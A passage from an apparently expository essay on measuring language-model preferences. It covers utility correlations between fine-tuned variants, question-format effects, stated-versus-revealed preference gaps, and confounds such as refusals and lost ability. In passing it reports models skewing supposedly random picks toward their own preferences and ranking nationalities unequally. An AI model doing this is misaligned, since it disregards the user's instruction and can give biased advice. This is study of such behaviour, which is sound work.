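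Testing this requires many variants. With ten, a researcher could calculate the utility correlation for each of the 45 pairs, measure how differently the two models in each pair respond to ordinary requests, and check whether pairs with lower correlations differ more. The 45 pairs aren't independent, since each variant appears in nine, so the researcher can shuffle the variants' names in one of the two sets of measurements several thousand times and count how often the shuffled data show an equally strong relationship. If 1 − r passed this test for several kinds of behaviour, it would be reasonable to call it a behavioural distance for those kinds.

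### How much depends on the question

Utilities estimated with one question format may not even predict answers in another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a separate case study, high-level findings by Mazeika and colleagues didn't replicate once indifference was an allowed answer.

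Other studies compare the general principles a model endorses (its stated preferences) with the preferences its choices reveal in specific situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then put them in specific situations. The probability of following a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

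Some of this change isn't inconsistency. In one pair of situations, a car can swerve to avoid five pedestrians, but it would hit one person in the first situation and two in the second. A model could reasonably swerve only in the first. In another test, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in the specific one the model must choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, so even a model that objects to stereotypes has to pick one. Small samples also add to the difference. If a model had a 50% chance of following a principle in both settings and answered ten questions in each, the observed shares would differ by about 18 percentage points on average.

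Letting a model decline to choose between values can greatly change how well its stated ranking of them correlates with its choices in specific situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Ranking the values from the remaining answers raised the correlation with forced choices in the dilemmas, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. With only 16 values, the 95% intervals would be wide, at roughly −0.33 to 0.63 and 0.31 to 0.89, but the correlation rose across models.

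When the models could decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. This suggests that forced choices can make weak preferences look definite. It doesn't show that the models had no preferences, because Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers and sometimes had few others left to rank. To find out how much forced choice affects a comparison of variants, a researcher can offer both models a "no preference" option on a sample of pairs. If the models agree on nearly all the pairs where both state a preference, most of their disagreement is on pairs where at least one of them is indifferent.

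The twelve-task study of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 tested another change of question, offering two tasks in a row as a single option. The rating of a sequence correlated with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, so the ratings partly predicted choices the models hadn't yet made, but the sums were far from exact. The study set the rating of doing nothing to zero, so two tasks with positive ratings should together beat doing nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of the same tasks below it, possibly because two tasks are more work than one.

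### Other reasons for a low correlation

Even a well-measured difference between two variants' utilities can come from something other than a change in preference. The most likely causes require different tests.

#### Refusal habits

A variant may refuse some tasks more often than the starting model does, which can shift those tasks' utilities. Slama and colleagues recorded how many attempts each model needed to give a usable answer. They also measured preferences while writing the first words of the model's reply or telling it how to begin, which produced valid answers in more than 90% of trials. A researcher can measure both variants with and without such an opening. If r rises from 0.60 to 0.90 with the opening, most of the difference was in the models' willingness to answer.

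Refusals can also express a preference, as the donation advice suggests, so treating all of this difference as error would be wrong. But they aren't a reliable sign of dislike. On the reading questions, one of the five models refused more often when the money would go to recipients it ranked high.

#### Lost ability

A variant may be avoiding proofs because it can no longer finish them. Besides the checks described earlier, a researcher can test this by asking which of two tasks a different assistant should complete. If proofs return to their old place in the variant's ranking, it was probably avoiding them because it couldn't do them. If they stay near the bottom, a change in preference is more likely. The starting model has to answer the new question too.

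#### Poor instruction-following

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at answering the question it was asked. Slama and colleagues checked for this by asking their models to rank the recipients alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly. The equivalent check for forced choices is to keep the template but ask the model to choose the task whose title comes first alphabetically.

Suppose a variant gets 90% of these questions right. If it either follows the instruction or picks at random, it picks at random 20% of the time. It then chooses a task 86% of the time that it would otherwise choose 95% of the time, and the fitted utility gap falls from 1.64 to 1.08. Random answers mostly shrink the utilities and make them less reliable, so correcting r for attenuation should remove most of their effect. If r is still low after the correction, it needs another explanation.

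#### A character that appears only in this format

A fine-tuned model may have learned to answer A/B questions in a certain way while behaving normally elsewhere. This is a particular risk if the training data contained such questions, as in the citizens' assembly experiment. To test for it, a researcher can present the same tasks as a work queue and let each model, acting as an agent, choose what to do next.

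| Comparison | Forced choice | Work queue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and variant | 0.40 | 0.95 |

These invented results would show a change in preferences only in the forced-choice format, provided the starting model's utilities were similar in both formats. If the starting model's utilities in the two formats also correlated at only 0.40, the formats would be measuring different things, and neither could be used to check the other. A correlation of 0.40 in both columns would be much better evidence that the variant's preferences had changed.

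### Values, a persona or a summary of answers

Researchers disagree about what fitted utilities represent. Mazeika and colleagues take the coherence of large models' choices as a sign of emerging values, and the open-ended answers support this view. Betley and colleagues define a value more narrowly, as a preference that reflects a general principle, and don't assume that a model acts on it in every context. By that definition, an aversion to fraud could be a value, but a preference for one soup recipe over another probably isn't. The biased "random" picks fit this view well, because the models' preferences influenced choices that the user had asked them to make at random.

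The writing experiment counts against the stronger view that values motivate a model as desires motivate a person. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods aren't finding desires, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. But a model that ranks people of one nationality above those of another could still do harm by giving biased advice, even if it never works harder for the people it favours.

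Another view is that utilities describe a persona that the model plays when it answers. The large effect of persona prompts on Gemma's utilities supports this, while the slacker persona's apparent aversion to crime counts somewhat against it. Utilities could still predict behaviour on this view, as long as the model plays the same persona when it answers the pairwise choices and when it acts. Since most users interact with the default assistant, its preferences may matter in practice whether or not they reflect anything beyond the persona.

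Any fitted utilities summarise a model's answers, and the most cautious view is that they do nothing more. Slama and colleagues come close to this view when they say that their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals. But it would be surprising for preferences to predict refusals or supposedly random picks if utilities only summarised answers to one kind of question.

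A researcher can test these views on a pair of variants by giving both models the same persona prompt. Suppose their utilities correlate at r = 0.40 without a prompt. If training mostly changed the default character, the prompt should replace that character in both models and bring r close to the limit set by reliability. If training changed preferences that don't depend on the character, r should stay well below that limit. The prompt shouldn't mention the tasks, since a detailed description could determine the answers and make almost any two models agree.
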